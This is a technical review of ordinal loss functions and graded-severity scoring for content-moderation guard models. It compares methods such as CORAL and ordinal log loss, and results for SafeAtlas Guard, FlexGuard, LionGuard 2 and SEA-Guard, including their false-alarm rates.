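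Neural networks reduce this problem because the score can be a complicated function of the text, so swearing can count differently in a rant and in a recipe. But each item still gets only one score, and all items share the same cut-points. Model A's prediction would require cut-points 0.20 apart, while model B's would require gaps of 0.75 and 2.60, so no single threshold model could make both predictions. If the cut-points are 0, 2 and 4, the best available prediction for an item that is equally likely to be a song lyric or a real threat is 12% safe, 38% low, 38% moderate and 12% severe. Most of the probability goes to the two middle tiers, although neither reading of the item belongs there.

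Developers can give some features a separate weight at each threshold. For the survey, Williams and Quiroz did this only for household income, which raised the number of weights from 5 to 8. A model that treated the categories as unrelated would have needed 20. But separate weights can make the probabilities at different thresholds contradict one another.

### Why CORAL's thresholds cannot contradict one another

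Many neural networks for ordered labels turn the tiers into yes-or-no questions. With four tiers, the network estimates the probabilities that an item is low or worse, moderate or worse, and severe. If each question has its own weights, these probabilities might be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.45. The probability of exactly "moderate" would then be 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. With a blocking threshold of 0.40, a platform that blocks only severe items would block this one, but a stricter platform that also blocks moderate items would allow it.

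Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, proposed a method called CORAL to prevent this. The three questions share all their weights, and each has only its own constant, or bias:

P(tier k or above) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b_k))

Here g is the network's score for the item, and b_k acts as a cut-point with the sign reversed. Training minimises the sum of the cross-entropies of the three questions. The probabilities are in the right order if b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ b₃, and Cao and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss is at its minimum. Suppose b₁ were smaller than b₂. Every item that is moderate or worse is also low or worse, so the correct answers to the first two questions differ only for items in the low tier, where they are "yes" and then "no". But the biases would make "yes" more probable for the second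 question than for the first. Changing one of the two biases to equal the other must therefore lower the loss.

The proof applies only to a fully trained model, so training that stops early could leave the biases out of order. Wang and colleagues avoid this in SafeAtlas-VL by adding a positive amount to each cut-point to get the next.

CORAL's loss also depends on distance, unlike the classic threshold model's loss. For a severe item, the correct answer to all three questions is "yes". Model A assigns "yes" probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, for a total loss of 2.41. Model B assigns 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, for a total loss of 1.07.

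Cao and colleagues tested CORAL on guessing people's ages from photographs. The table shows the average error in years over three training runs.

| Training method | MORPH-2 | AFAD | CACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, each age a separate class | 3.34 | 3.60 | 5.65 |
| Yes-or-no questions with separate weights | 2.83 | 3.51 | 5.38 |
| CORAL | **2.64** | **3.47** | **5.25** |

About 70% of the improvement came from using threshold questions, and the rest came from making the answers consistent. Without CORAL, the answers contradicted each other an average of 0.8 to 2.3 times per photograph, depending on the run, and did so more often when the predicted age was wrong.

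A single score works well for age, which varies along one line, but harm may not vary that way. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* also notes that sharing weights may limit what the network can learn. CORN, a later method, keeps the answers consistent without sharing weights.

### Three losses based on distance

A developer can also keep an ordinary output layer, with one probability per tier, and change only the loss. In the formulas below, y is the number of the true tier and p_i is the probability the model gives to tier i.

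**Soft labels** replace the usual target, which is 1 for the true tier and 0 for the others, with

q_i = e^(−β|i − y|) / (the sum of e^(−β|j − y|) over all tiers j)

The loss is the cross-entropy against these targets. With β = 2, the targets for a severe item are 0.865 for severe, 0.117 for moderate, 0.016 for low and 0.002 for safe. A larger β brings the targets closer to the ordinary label.

**Earth mover's distance** is the least work needed to move the predicted probability to the true tier, where work means probability multiplied by distance. Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, use a squared version that is easy to calculate for ordered classes:

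the sum over tiers of (F_i − T_i)²

F_i is the predicted probability of tier i or below, and T_i is 1 if the true tier is i or below and 0 otherwise. In this example, T is 0 at the first three tiers. Model A's F values there are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the sum of their squares gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.91. Model B's F values are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, which give a loss of 0.37.

**Ordinal log loss** penalises the probability on each wrong tier. Castagnos, Mihelich and Dognin (2022), in *A simple log-based loss function for ordinal text classification*, define it as

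the sum over tiers of −|i − y|^α × ln(1 − p_i)

With α = 1, model A's loss is 3 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.051 + 0.051 = 2.23, and model B's is 0.95. With α = 2, the losses are 6.49 and 1.36, because a mistake of three tiers then counts nine times as much as a mistake of one. This loss is the log-bilinear loss that Resheff and colleagues proposed in 2017, with the distance between tiers raised to the power α as the penalty.

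| Loss for a severe item | Model A (0.50 on "safe") | Model B (0.50 on "moderate") |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Soft labels, β = 2 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Ordinal log loss, α = 1 | 2.23 | 0.95 |
| CORAL's three questions | 2.41 | 1.07 |

The losses differ most when a model is confidently wrong. As the probability it gives "safe" for a severe item approaches 1, squared earth mover's distance rises toward its maximum of 3, while ordinal log loss grows without limit.

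Without the square, earth mover's distance is the sum of each tier's probability multiplied by its distance from the correct tier, which is a case of the bilinear loss from the last section. Hou and colleagues found that training with this loss alone got stuck at nearly equal probabilities for every class, and Castagnos and colleagues also had trouble with it. The squared version can be inaccurate on its own when there are many classes. *Relaxed Earth Mover's Distances for Chain- and Tree-connected Spaces* (2016) reports that on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was low with the squared loss alone and highest when it was combined with cross-entropy.

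### What the losses do to the probabilities

An operator who wants to weigh the harms of different errors needs probabilities that match real frequencies, and some ordinal losses distort them. Suppose 80% of the items with certain features are safe and 20% are severe. The table shows the prediction that gives the lowest average loss over such items.

| Loss | Safe | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
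| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Soft labels, β = 2 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Ordinal log loss, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Half cross-entropy, half ordinal log loss | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |

When 80% of a group of items are safe and 20% are severe, the best prediction under ordinal log loss gives "severe" no probability at all. Probability on "severe" would be three tiers off for the safe items, while probability on "low" is penalized less on average. On a platform that blocks only severe content, a guard that learned this prediction perfectly would miss every severe item in the group, however low the operator set the threshold. Squared earth mover's distance avoids this problem because its average is lowest when the predicted probability of each tier or higher matches the real frequency.

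Soft labels cause a milder problem in the other direction. With β = 2, the target for a moderate item includes a 10% probability of "severe", so a lenient platform that blocks anything with more than a 3.8% chance of being severe would block items that are certainly moderate.

*SLACE* (Nachmani, Genossar and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further flaw in soft labels and ordinal log loss. Moving probability closer to the true tier should always lower the loss, but with these methods it sometimes raises it. Applied to a severe item, the paper's example compares two predictions that both give "severe" 0.10. The first divides the rest between moderate (0.40) and low (0.50), and the second puts practically all of it on moderate. The second is clearly better, but its ordinal log loss is 2.30, against 1.90 for the first, because the logarithm penalizes a single probability of 0.90 more than two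 smaller ones. Squared earth mover's distance ranks them correctly, with a loss of 1.06 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

To fix this, Nachmani and colleagues replace each tier's probability in the soft-label loss with the total probability of that tier and all others at least as close to the true tier. They also treat mistakes on rare classes as larger. In tests with decision trees on ten tabular datasets with ordered classes, the new loss had a mean absolute error of 0.402, compared with 0.405 for ordinal log loss and 0.431 for cross-entropy. The gain over ordinal log loss was larger when every class counted equally (0.594 against 0.622), which matters for a rare severe tier. The researchers picked the best setting of each ordinal loss separately for every dataset and measure, whereas cross-entropy had no such setting.

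### A controlled comparison on text

In *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) listed the properties of eight losses, then compared them on the same text data.

| Loss | Lowest for a certain, correct prediction | Guarantees a single peak | Convex | Attention to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | yes | low |
| Ordinal log loss | yes | no | yes | high |
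| Mixed loss | yes | no | yes | high |
| Soft labels | no | no | yes | low |
| Earth mover's distance | yes | no | yes | low |
| CORAL | yes | no | yes | low |
| V-shaped logits | no | yes | no | low |
| Weighted kappa loss | yes | no | no | low |

An output has a single peak if the probabilities decrease on both sides of the most probable tier, as they do in model B but not in model A. V-shaped logits force the output to have a single peak. Weighted kappa loss trains directly on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement. Kasa and colleagues' own proposal is the mixed loss, λ × cross-entropy + (1 − λ) × ordinal log loss.

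They call the first property a "proper scoring rule" and say that it helps to produce calibrated probabilities. But a scoring rule is normally called proper only if the average loss is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies. Ordinal log loss meets their definition but not the usual one, as the example with 20% severe items shows. Their low rating for earth mover's distance is also debatable, since the squared version penalizes model A's mistake about 2.4 times as much as model B's, which is close to the ratio for ordinal log loss with α = 1.

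The experiments used three datasets. Amazon Reviews has 210,000 product reviews with one to five stars, and SST-5 has 12,000 sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale. The third dataset was 250,000 sentence pairs taken from SNLI, in which the first sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. The researchers trained each of two language models, TinyBERT (14.5 million parameters) and BERT-base (110 million), five times with each loss. The table gives the results on Amazon Reviews.

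| Loss | TinyBERT: F1 | TinyBERT: off by two or more stars | BERT-base: F1 | BERT-base: off by two or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.3 | 9.7% | 58.6 | 6.2% |
| Ordinal log loss | 53.0 | **7.6%** | 58.6 | **5.2%** |
| Mixed loss | **54.4** | 8.5% | **58.9** | 5.5% |
| Soft labels | 53.7 | 9.7% | 58.4 | 6.3% |
| Earth mover's distance | 53.4 | 9.6% | 58.0 | 5.8% |
| Weighted kappa loss | 51.5 | 9.3% | 58.2 | 5.6% |

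Ordinal log loss cut TinyBERT's distant mistakes by about a fifth but lowered its F1. Kasa and colleagues saw this trade-off in several other comparisons. The worst case was BERT-base on SST-5, where F1 fell from 48.4 to 45.6 and distant mistakes fell only from 7.5% to 7.3%.

The mixed loss had a slightly higher F1 than cross-entropy and fewer distant mistakes in all six combinations of model and dataset. With BERT-base, though, F1 rose by at most 0.8 points, less than the variation between training runs. The mixed loss also has settings to tune, unlike cross-entropy.

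Using a larger model helped more than changing the loss. Moving from TinyBERT to BERT-base with plain cross-entropy cut distant mistakes from 9.7% to 6.2%. Kasa and colleagues also found that the advantage of ordinal log loss shrank in larger models. Castagnos and colleagues had tested only a tiny BERT model and assumed the advantage would carry over to larger ones.

The mixed loss's advantage shrank less when there was little training data. Trained on a tenth of the Amazon reviews, BERT-base was off by two or more stars on 8.7% of reviews with cross-entropy and 6.6% with the mixed loss. With a tenth of SST-5, roughly a thousand sentences, the figures were 12.5% and 10.2%. An ordinal loss therefore seems most likely to help guard developers when they have few severity labels, as they often do (BingoGuard had 2,600).

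CORAL did badly on both five-step scales. With TinyBERT on SST-5 its F1 was 10.9, so the model probably gave almost every sentence the same rating. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains part of this. Castagnos and colleagues got much better results from CORAL at rates about ten times higher than Kasa and colleagues used, but it still came last in their tests on Amazon Reviews and SST-5. On SNLI, which has only three labels, it performed about as well as the other losses.

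### Do the names of the tiers already convey their order?

Language models learn from their general training that "bad" lies between "terrible" and "neutral". A guard model that outputs "moderate" or "severe" could use this learned order and might not need an ordinal loss.

Kasa and colleagues tried two ways of using the meaning of the label words. In one, BERT-base read a text together with a sentence such as "indicates negative sentiment" and judged whether the two matched. They repeated this for every label and chose the best match, so five labels take five passes through the model. In the other, a generative model wrote the label as a word. To test whether the meaning of the words mattered, they also trained versions in which the labels were "cat", "lion", "zebra", "dog" and "snake".

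With plenty of data, the animal names worked nearly as well as the meaningful labels. The meaningful labels always helped on SST-5, the smallest dataset, but on the other two they made a clear difference only when training used a quarter of the data or less. The matching method did especially well with little data. When trained on a tenth of SST-5, it was off by two or more steps on 8.5% of sentences, a lower rate than with the mixed loss.

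The researchers repeated the test with Llama-7B, a generative model with 7 billion parameters.

| | Meaningful labels: F1 | Animal names: F1 | Meaningful labels: within one step | Animal names: within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 60.8 | 58.6 | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| Amazon Reviews | 62.7 | 62.4 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| SNLI | 90.2 | 89.1 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The difference shows up mainly in F1, which ignores order, and hardly at all in within-one accuracy, so it is weak evidence for Kasa and colleagues' claim that the model recognises the order of the labels. Even with "zebra" as the label for three stars, the model stayed within one step of the correct rating 96% of the time on Amazon Reviews. It must have learned the order from the reviews, where three-star texts resemble two-star and four-star ones. This supports the earlier point that cross-entropy can produce mostly near mistakes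 without ordinal training.

A guard's tier names probably matter most when severity labels are scarce. The names "low", "moderate" and "severe" convey an order, but it's less clear that "controversial" falls between "safe" and "unsafe".

### Newer tests and larger models

Later results also depend on the data. In *Improving Readability Assessment with Ordinal Log-Loss*, Lim and Lee (2024) used RoBERTa to grade the difficulty of English school texts and MacBERT for Chinese ones.

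| Texts | Accuracy: cross-entropy | Accuracy: ordinal log loss | Within one level: cross-entropy | Within one level: ordinal log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Core (168 texts, 5 levels) | 29.4% | 34.1% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Cambridge exams (300 texts, 5 levels) | 68.0% | 67.3% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| OneStopEnglish (567 texts, 3 levels) | 97.5% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| Chinese textbooks (2,621 texts, 12 levels) | 36.4% | 36.8% | 68.6% | 74.0% |
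| Chinese children's books (2,260 texts, 12 levels) | 28.5% | 23.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |

The largest gain came on the smallest dataset, in line with Kasa and colleagues' results. These figures are for α = 1. Raising α to 2 cut accuracy on the Cambridge texts to 56%, but 98% of predictions were within one level of the correct one. The model made fewer distant mistakes but chose the exact level less often, as one would expect if the loss pushes uncertain items towards the middle.

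Developers of larger language models often add a distance term to cross-entropy or change its targets. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains models on targets that favour values near the correct one, much like soft labels. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens the targets without regard to distance, did far worse, so the benefit came from the distances. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses squared earth mover's distance to rate advertisements from 1 to 5.

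*Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for the gap between the true score and the model's average predicted score. This penalty can be zero even when the model gives the true tier no probability. For example, if the model gives a moderate item (tier 2) a probability of 1/3 for safe (tier 0) and 2/3 for severe (tier 3), the average is 2 and the penalty is zero, so only the cross-entropy term corrects the model.

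An operator can correct a model's probabilities after training instead of retraining it. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) found in *CORDIAL* that language models' probabilities over ordered scales are often too extreme or too compressed, and that they are consistently skewed towards one end of the scale. Their correction has only five parameters, so it needs few labelled examples. With 5 to 100 labels, it had the lowest loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests on reviews and transcripts. More flexible methods did better only with hundreds or thousands of labels. The correction also preserves order, so if one item is more likely than another to reach every severity threshold, it remains so afterwards.

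One study of news comments suggests that the quality of the labels limits how well an ordinal loss can work. In *Stay on Topic, Please*, Alshehri, Stanojevic and colleagues (2021) graded comments on four levels of relevance to an article and used a loss that grew with the distance between the predicted and true levels. Accuracy stayed about the same overall but improved when they trained on comments the annotators agreed on.

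### Distance has no direction

All the losses described so far, except the one from Nachmani and colleagues, give a mistake the same penalty in both directions, so they penalize calling a safe item severe as much as calling a severe item safe. For example, the mirror image of model A's prediction, for an item that is truly safe, is 0.40 for safe, 0.05 for low, 0.05 for moderate and 0.50 for severe. Its squared earth mover's distance is 0.91 and its ordinal log loss is 2.23, the same as for model A. Nachmani and colleagues' loss can penalize the two mistakes differently, but only because one tier is rarer than the other, not because one mistake does more damage.

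The simplest remedy is a weight for each true tier. *Comparison of End-to-end Speech Assessment Models for the NOCASA 2025 Challenge* (2025) multiplies ordinal log loss by such a weight to compensate for rare classes, and a guard developer could use it to penalize mistakes on severe items more heavily. This is enough at the ends of the scale, because every mistake on a severe item rates it too low and every mistake on a safe item rates it too high. It isn't enough in the middle, because a larger weight on moderate items increases the penalty for calling them severe as well as the penalty for calling them low.

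A cost matrix can supply weights that depend on the direction of the error. Cao and colleagues describe a 2007 method by Li and Lin that uses the same threshold questions as CORAL and weights each one by the difference between the costs of predicting the tiers on either side of its threshold. For example, the matrix might assign a severe item a cost of 12 for being labelled safe, 6 for low and 2 for moderate, but assign a safe item a cost of 1 for being labelled low, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe.

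| True tier | Weight of "low or worse?" | Weight of "moderate or worse?" | Weight of "severe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's loss on the severe item rises from 2.41 to 9.19, while its loss for the opposite error on the safe item stays at 2.41. Model B, which puts most of its misplaced probability on "moderate", has a loss of 2.56. The weights for four tiers fit in a table of 12 numbers. Cao and colleagues cite an objection that separate weights for every training example are impractical, but they were working with dozens of ages.

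These weights can bring back contradictory probabilities. CORAL's proof requires each question to have the same weight for all items. Li and Lin's version allows the weights to vary, but only if each extra tier of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. In real deployments, the penalty often jumps at the tier where blocking starts. If a platform blocks from moderate up, labelling a severe item moderate does no harm, while labelling it low is as bad as labelling it safe. The second tier of error then adds a large penalty and the third adds none, which breaks the condition. A developer with such penalties would have to force the cut-points into order, as Wang and colleagues do.

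Direction-dependent weights also shift the model's probabilities, as the cost weights in the last section do. If each threshold question counts five times as much when the correct answer is "yes", the model gives an item with a real 10% chance of being moderate or worse a probability of 36%. An operator who then lowers the blocking threshold because missing harm is worse than a false alarm corrects for that difference twice.

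## What have ordinal and continuous scores achieved in moderation?

Most experiments with ordinal losses have used reviews, school texts or photographs. The evidence from moderation comes mainly from two guard models, SafeAtlas Guard and FlexGuard, which give each item a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator chooses the score at which blocking starts.

### SafeAtlas Guard

Wang and colleagues train SafeAtlas Guard in two stages. They first fine-tune Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, with ordinary cross-entropy to write the name of an item's level and its harm category. They then freeze the model's parameters and train the ordinal head described earlier, a small component with four cut-points. It takes the model's internal representation of the item and gives a probability for each of the five levels.

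The targets for the head are smoothed. For an item at level y, the target for level i is proportional to

e^(−(i − y)² / (2γ²)), with γ = 0.75

An item at the top level then has a target of 69% for that level, 29% for the next one down and 2% for the middle level. Wang and colleagues smooth the targets because the boundaries between levels are unclear and hard targets can make the head overconfident. As with the soft labels in the last section, the resulting probabilities don't match real frequencies. For example, an item that certainly belongs one level below the top gets a target of 22% for the top level.

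The risk score comes from the expected level μ, which is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability:

score = 100 × (μ − 1) / 4

A head that matched its smoothed targets exactly would give the five levels scores of 8, 26, 50, 74 and 92.

On 5,000 held-out items, the largest model (8 billion parameters) chose the correct level 71.5% of the time and was within one level 96.6% of the time. The smallest (2 billion) scored 69.2% and 94.3%. The levels counted as correct come from three other guard models for requests and responses, and from GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o for images, so these figures mostly measure how well the model predicts other models' labels.

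The comparison with human judgement is more informative. On 600 items graded by people, the 8B model's level matched the most common human choice for 59.8% of items, compared with 52.5% for the dataset's own labels. The model was within one level of that choice for 91.7% of items, compared with 83.8% for the labels. The model agreed with people more often than its training labels did, probably because training on 1.5 million examples averages out some of the labelling models' quirks.

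Wang and colleagues also asked five annotators which of two items was riskier, for 600 pairs with different scores.

| Difference between the scores | Higher-scored item riskier | Equal risk | Lower-scored item riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

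Although large differences in score are reliable, those under 15 points often aren't, so the scale is less precise than it looks. An operator who moves the threshold from 40 to 45 is separating items that people can hardly rank.

### How much does the ordinal loss add?

To separate the effects of labels, scores and losses, Wang and colleagues trained five versions of the guard and compared their average F1 on 11 public tests. The ranges below cover the three model sizes.

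| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the lowest and highest levels, as safe and unsafe | 67.8–68.3 |
| Trained to write one of five level names | 77.9–78.7 |
| Same model, with the probabilities of the names averaged into a score | 79.6–80.9 |
| Ordinal head with hard targets | 79.8–80.9 |
| Ordinal head with smoothed targets | 80.4–81.2 |

Graded labels bring the largest gain, about 10 points, and turning the output into a score adds about two more. The third version has no ordinal training. It averages the values 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, weighted by the probability of each level name. It performs almost as well as the ordinal head with hard targets, so the ordinal loss adds almost nothing with hard targets and less than one point with smoothed ones.

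The 10 points probably overstate what graded labels contribute. The safe/unsafe version discards every item from the three middle levels, so it trains on fewer examples and none of the doubtful ones. A fairer comparison would keep those items and label each one safe or unsafe.

Some of the two-point gain from a continuous score may simply come from the choice of threshold. Wang and colleagues use validation data to choose a separate score threshold for each test, from 20 to 65. A guard that only names a level can't be adjusted this way.

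SafeAtlas Guard-8B has the same advantage in the comparison with other guards, which used their built-in decision rules. It averages 81.2 on the 11 tests, compared with 76.8 for the best other guard that can be run on all of them. On seven of the tests, SafeAtlas Guard-8B's threshold is 20, low enough to flag a typical item from the second-lowest level, where only about one request in five was labelled unsafe in the data used to define the levels. High F1 scores at that threshold could come with many over-refusals.

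### FlexGuard

FlexGuard, from Ding and colleagues, is built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. It writes out its reasoning following a rubric, then gives a harm category and a score. The score is divided into five tiers of 20 points each, from benign to extreme.

The public datasets used for training had only safe/unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues had another language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each item with the rubric. On 1,000 items that people had also graded, the rank correlation between Doubao's scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses.

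They then adjusted the scores to agree with the original labels. They multiplied a safe item's score by 0.4, which puts it between 0 and 40. They multiplied an unsafe item's score by 0.6 and added 40, which puts it between 40 and 100. This corrects items that Doubao misread, but it also moves items between tiers. If Doubao gives an unsafe item 50, in the middle of the moderate tier, the adjusted score is 70, in the high tier. A lenient platform that wants to allow moderate content and uses the default threshold of 60 would then block the item.

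This may be why choosing thresholds on separate data helped so much in the loose setting, where only high and extreme items count as unsafe. F1 on responses rose from 77.0 with the default threshold to 82.4.

Training starts with ordinary supervised learning, in which the score is just text for the model to write. A stage of reinforcement learning follows. The model writes eight answers for each item and learns to favour those that earn more than the average reward. A correct category earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The score earns

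2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| / E

where E is the largest error possible for that target. If the target is 90, a prediction of 70 earns 1.11 and a prediction of 10 earns −1.56, so distant mistakes cost more, as with an ordinal loss.

A drawback of dividing by E is that the reward penalizes underrating a severe item less than an equally large error on a moderate one. The penalty for a 20-point error is 0.89 when the target is 90 but 1.60 when it is 50.

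### FlexGuard's results on FlexBench

FlexBench tests each guard under the strict, moderate and loose settings described earlier. The table gives each guard's average F1 over the three settings and its F1 in its worst setting.

| Guard | Prompts: average | Prompts: worst | Responses: average | Responses: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | **81.8** | **78.3** | **80.3** | **75.8** |
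| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.3 | 76.6 | 78.7 | **75.8** |
| Doubao-1.8 with written rules | 77.3 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 with written rules | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned thresholds | 75.1 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| BingoGuard-8B, tuned levels | 74.2 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 74.8 |

FlexGuard's clearest advantage is on prompts, where its score in its worst setting is higher than every rival's average. Ding and colleagues write that it leads GPT-5 by 9.64% on responses, but the scores in their table differ by 2.9 points, or 3.7%.

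Threshold tuning also lowered the scores of some models that FlexGuard was compared with. Qwen3Guard averages 77.8 on responses in its ordinary loose mode, which is higher than its tuned result. Using that score reduces FlexGuard's lead to 2.5 points. WildGuard averages 73.0 without tuning and 65.3 with it.

FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench because it learned from the same rubrics that the benchmark's annotators used. That advantage disappears on public tests with their own safe/unsafe labels. FlexGuard averages about 84 on prompts, level with BingoGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode. Its published average on responses is 88.3, but the six underlying scores average 87.6, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode. FlexGuard seems better at adapting to different levels of strictness, but not at detecting harm in general.

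Ding and colleagues also tested FlexGuard with parts of its training removed or changed.

| Training | Prompts: average F1 | Responses: average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for safe items and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Doubao's scores | unclear | 75.3 |
| Doubao's scores, adjusted to the labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for category only | 69.7 | 65.8 |
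| Reinforcement learning, reward for category and score | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The published prompt average for Doubao's unadjusted scores is 66.96, but the same row gives 73.14 for the worst setting. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

A 0–100 scale doesn't help by itself. The random scores, drawn from around 20 for safe items and around 80 for unsafe ones, contained no information about severity, and the guard did worse on responses with them than with plain labels. Real severity scores raised F1 on responses by 10.7 points, and adjusting them added 2.4. The final stage, which rewarded close scores, added another 2.6. As with SafeAtlas Guard, most of the improvement came from graded labels, and a smaller part from penalising mistakes by distance.

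### What an average score hides

A single score can hide a risk that the probabilities would show. To illustrate, we can number the four tiers from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe) and compare model A's earlier prediction with that of another model, C.

| | Safe | Low | Moderate | Severe | Expected tier | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 45 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.35 | 45 |

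Model A assigns the item a 40% chance of being severe, and model C assigns it a 0% chance. Suppose a lenient platform wants to block only severe content. A score threshold of 40 blocks the item under both models, which is an over-refusal if model C is right. A threshold of 50 allows the item under both models, which carries a 40% chance of letting severe content through if model A is right.

If the platform instead thresholds the probability of "severe", it can distinguish the two cases. With the 3.8% threshold from the earlier example, it blocks the item under model A and allows it under model C.

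An average can rank items in the wrong order. An item with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being severe has a score of 10, while a mild insult that is certain to be low severity has a score of 33. Any score threshold that blocks the first item also blocks the insult.

SafeAtlas Guard's ordinal head derives all its probabilities from one number, so it doesn't rank items the wrong way round. When that number rises, the average level and the probability of the top level both rise, so ranking items by either gives the same order. For example, with cut-points at 0, 2 and 4, blocking above a score of 32 gives the same decisions as blocking above a 3.8% chance of "severe". But a single number can't represent an item that could be either harmless or grave, as the last section explained.

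The version of SafeAtlas Guard that averages the probabilities of level names could represent such an item. An operator could read the probability of the top level before averaging. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

FlexGuard provides only a written score, with no probabilities to read, and its reward can push that score away from the average target. Suppose that, among items the model can't tell apart, 60% have a target of 10 and 40% have a target of 95. Always answering 10 earns an average of 0.57 points for the score, while always answering 44, the average target, earns 0.23. The model does best by answering 10 for all of them, so no threshold above 10 will catch the 40% that are extreme.

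Averaging can also hide risk in the training labels. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes guards for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. To label the training data, a language model reasons about each item ten times, rating it each time on a five-level scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). An item is labelled safe if its average is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and "sensitive" otherwise. If the model rates an item harmful three times and safe seven times, the average is 0.30 and the item is labelled safe. If the ratings are split five and five, it is labelled sensitive.

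Repeating the judgement made the labelling model more accurate. Its area under the precision-recall curve on prompts rose from 79.8 with one run to 82.7 with ten. Recording the ten votes as a probability for each severity level would keep this gain without treating disagreement between runs as moderate harm.

A guard can instead estimate a separate probability that a text reaches each severity level. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a small guard that the Singapore government uses, does this with two levels for four of its six harm categories. For self-harm, the first level is thinking about it and the second is acting on it. An operator could therefore block texts with even a low probability of reaching the second level, without blocking everyone who mentions thoughts of self-harm.

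There is no evidence yet that this design improves moderation. Tan and colleagues don't compare it with unordered outputs, and their main results come from a separate safe/unsafe output, which disagrees with the category outputs on about 4% of examples. The guard had an F1 of 88.1 on Singapore's mixed-language English, compared with 69.6 for the next-best system, but this lead seems to come mainly from local training data. The same design averaged 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained on public English datasets.

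### Over-refusals and severe misses

Ding and colleagues report only F1 for FlexGuard, so its over-refusal rate can't be determined. In the loose setting, 500 of the 2,000 test prompts count as unsafe, and FlexGuard's F1 is 78.3. It could have missed 10% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 13% of the allowable ones, or missed 30% and blocked 3%, since both combinations give an F1 of about 78. Half of the unsafe prompts are high severity and half are extreme, and F1 doesn't show how many of the extreme ones FlexGuard missed.

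Tan and colleagues also rely on F1, but two of their tests contain only harmful prompts and so measure misses directly. LionGuard 2 flagged every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests and 73.7% of those in SORRY-Bench. Tan and colleagues don't break down either result by severity.

Only Tasawong and colleagues publish false-alarm rates, the share of harmless items that each guard flags. The table shows their results for English prompts. The figures for cultural prompts, which ask for content on Southeast Asian topics, are averages over seven countries.

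| Guard | Cultural: area under precision-recall curve | Cultural: F1 | Cultural: false alarms | General: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-12B | **60.3** | 45.6 | 56.4% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 56.7 | **49.4** | **10.3%** | **12.0%** |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 55.3 | 49.0 | 35.9% | 20.7% |
| LionGuard 2 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 42.6% | 46.2% |

SEA-Guard-12B ranks the cultural prompts best, but at the standard threshold it flags more than half of the harmless ones. This contradicts Tasawong and colleagues' claim that their guards are robust against over-refusal because their scores follow human severity ratings more closely than other guards' scores do. A higher threshold would reduce over-refusals but miss more harmful prompts. Over-refusal also depends on the kind of prompt. On another set of cultural prompts, written by native speakers, SEA-Guard-12B flagged only 1.0% of the harmless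 ones in English.

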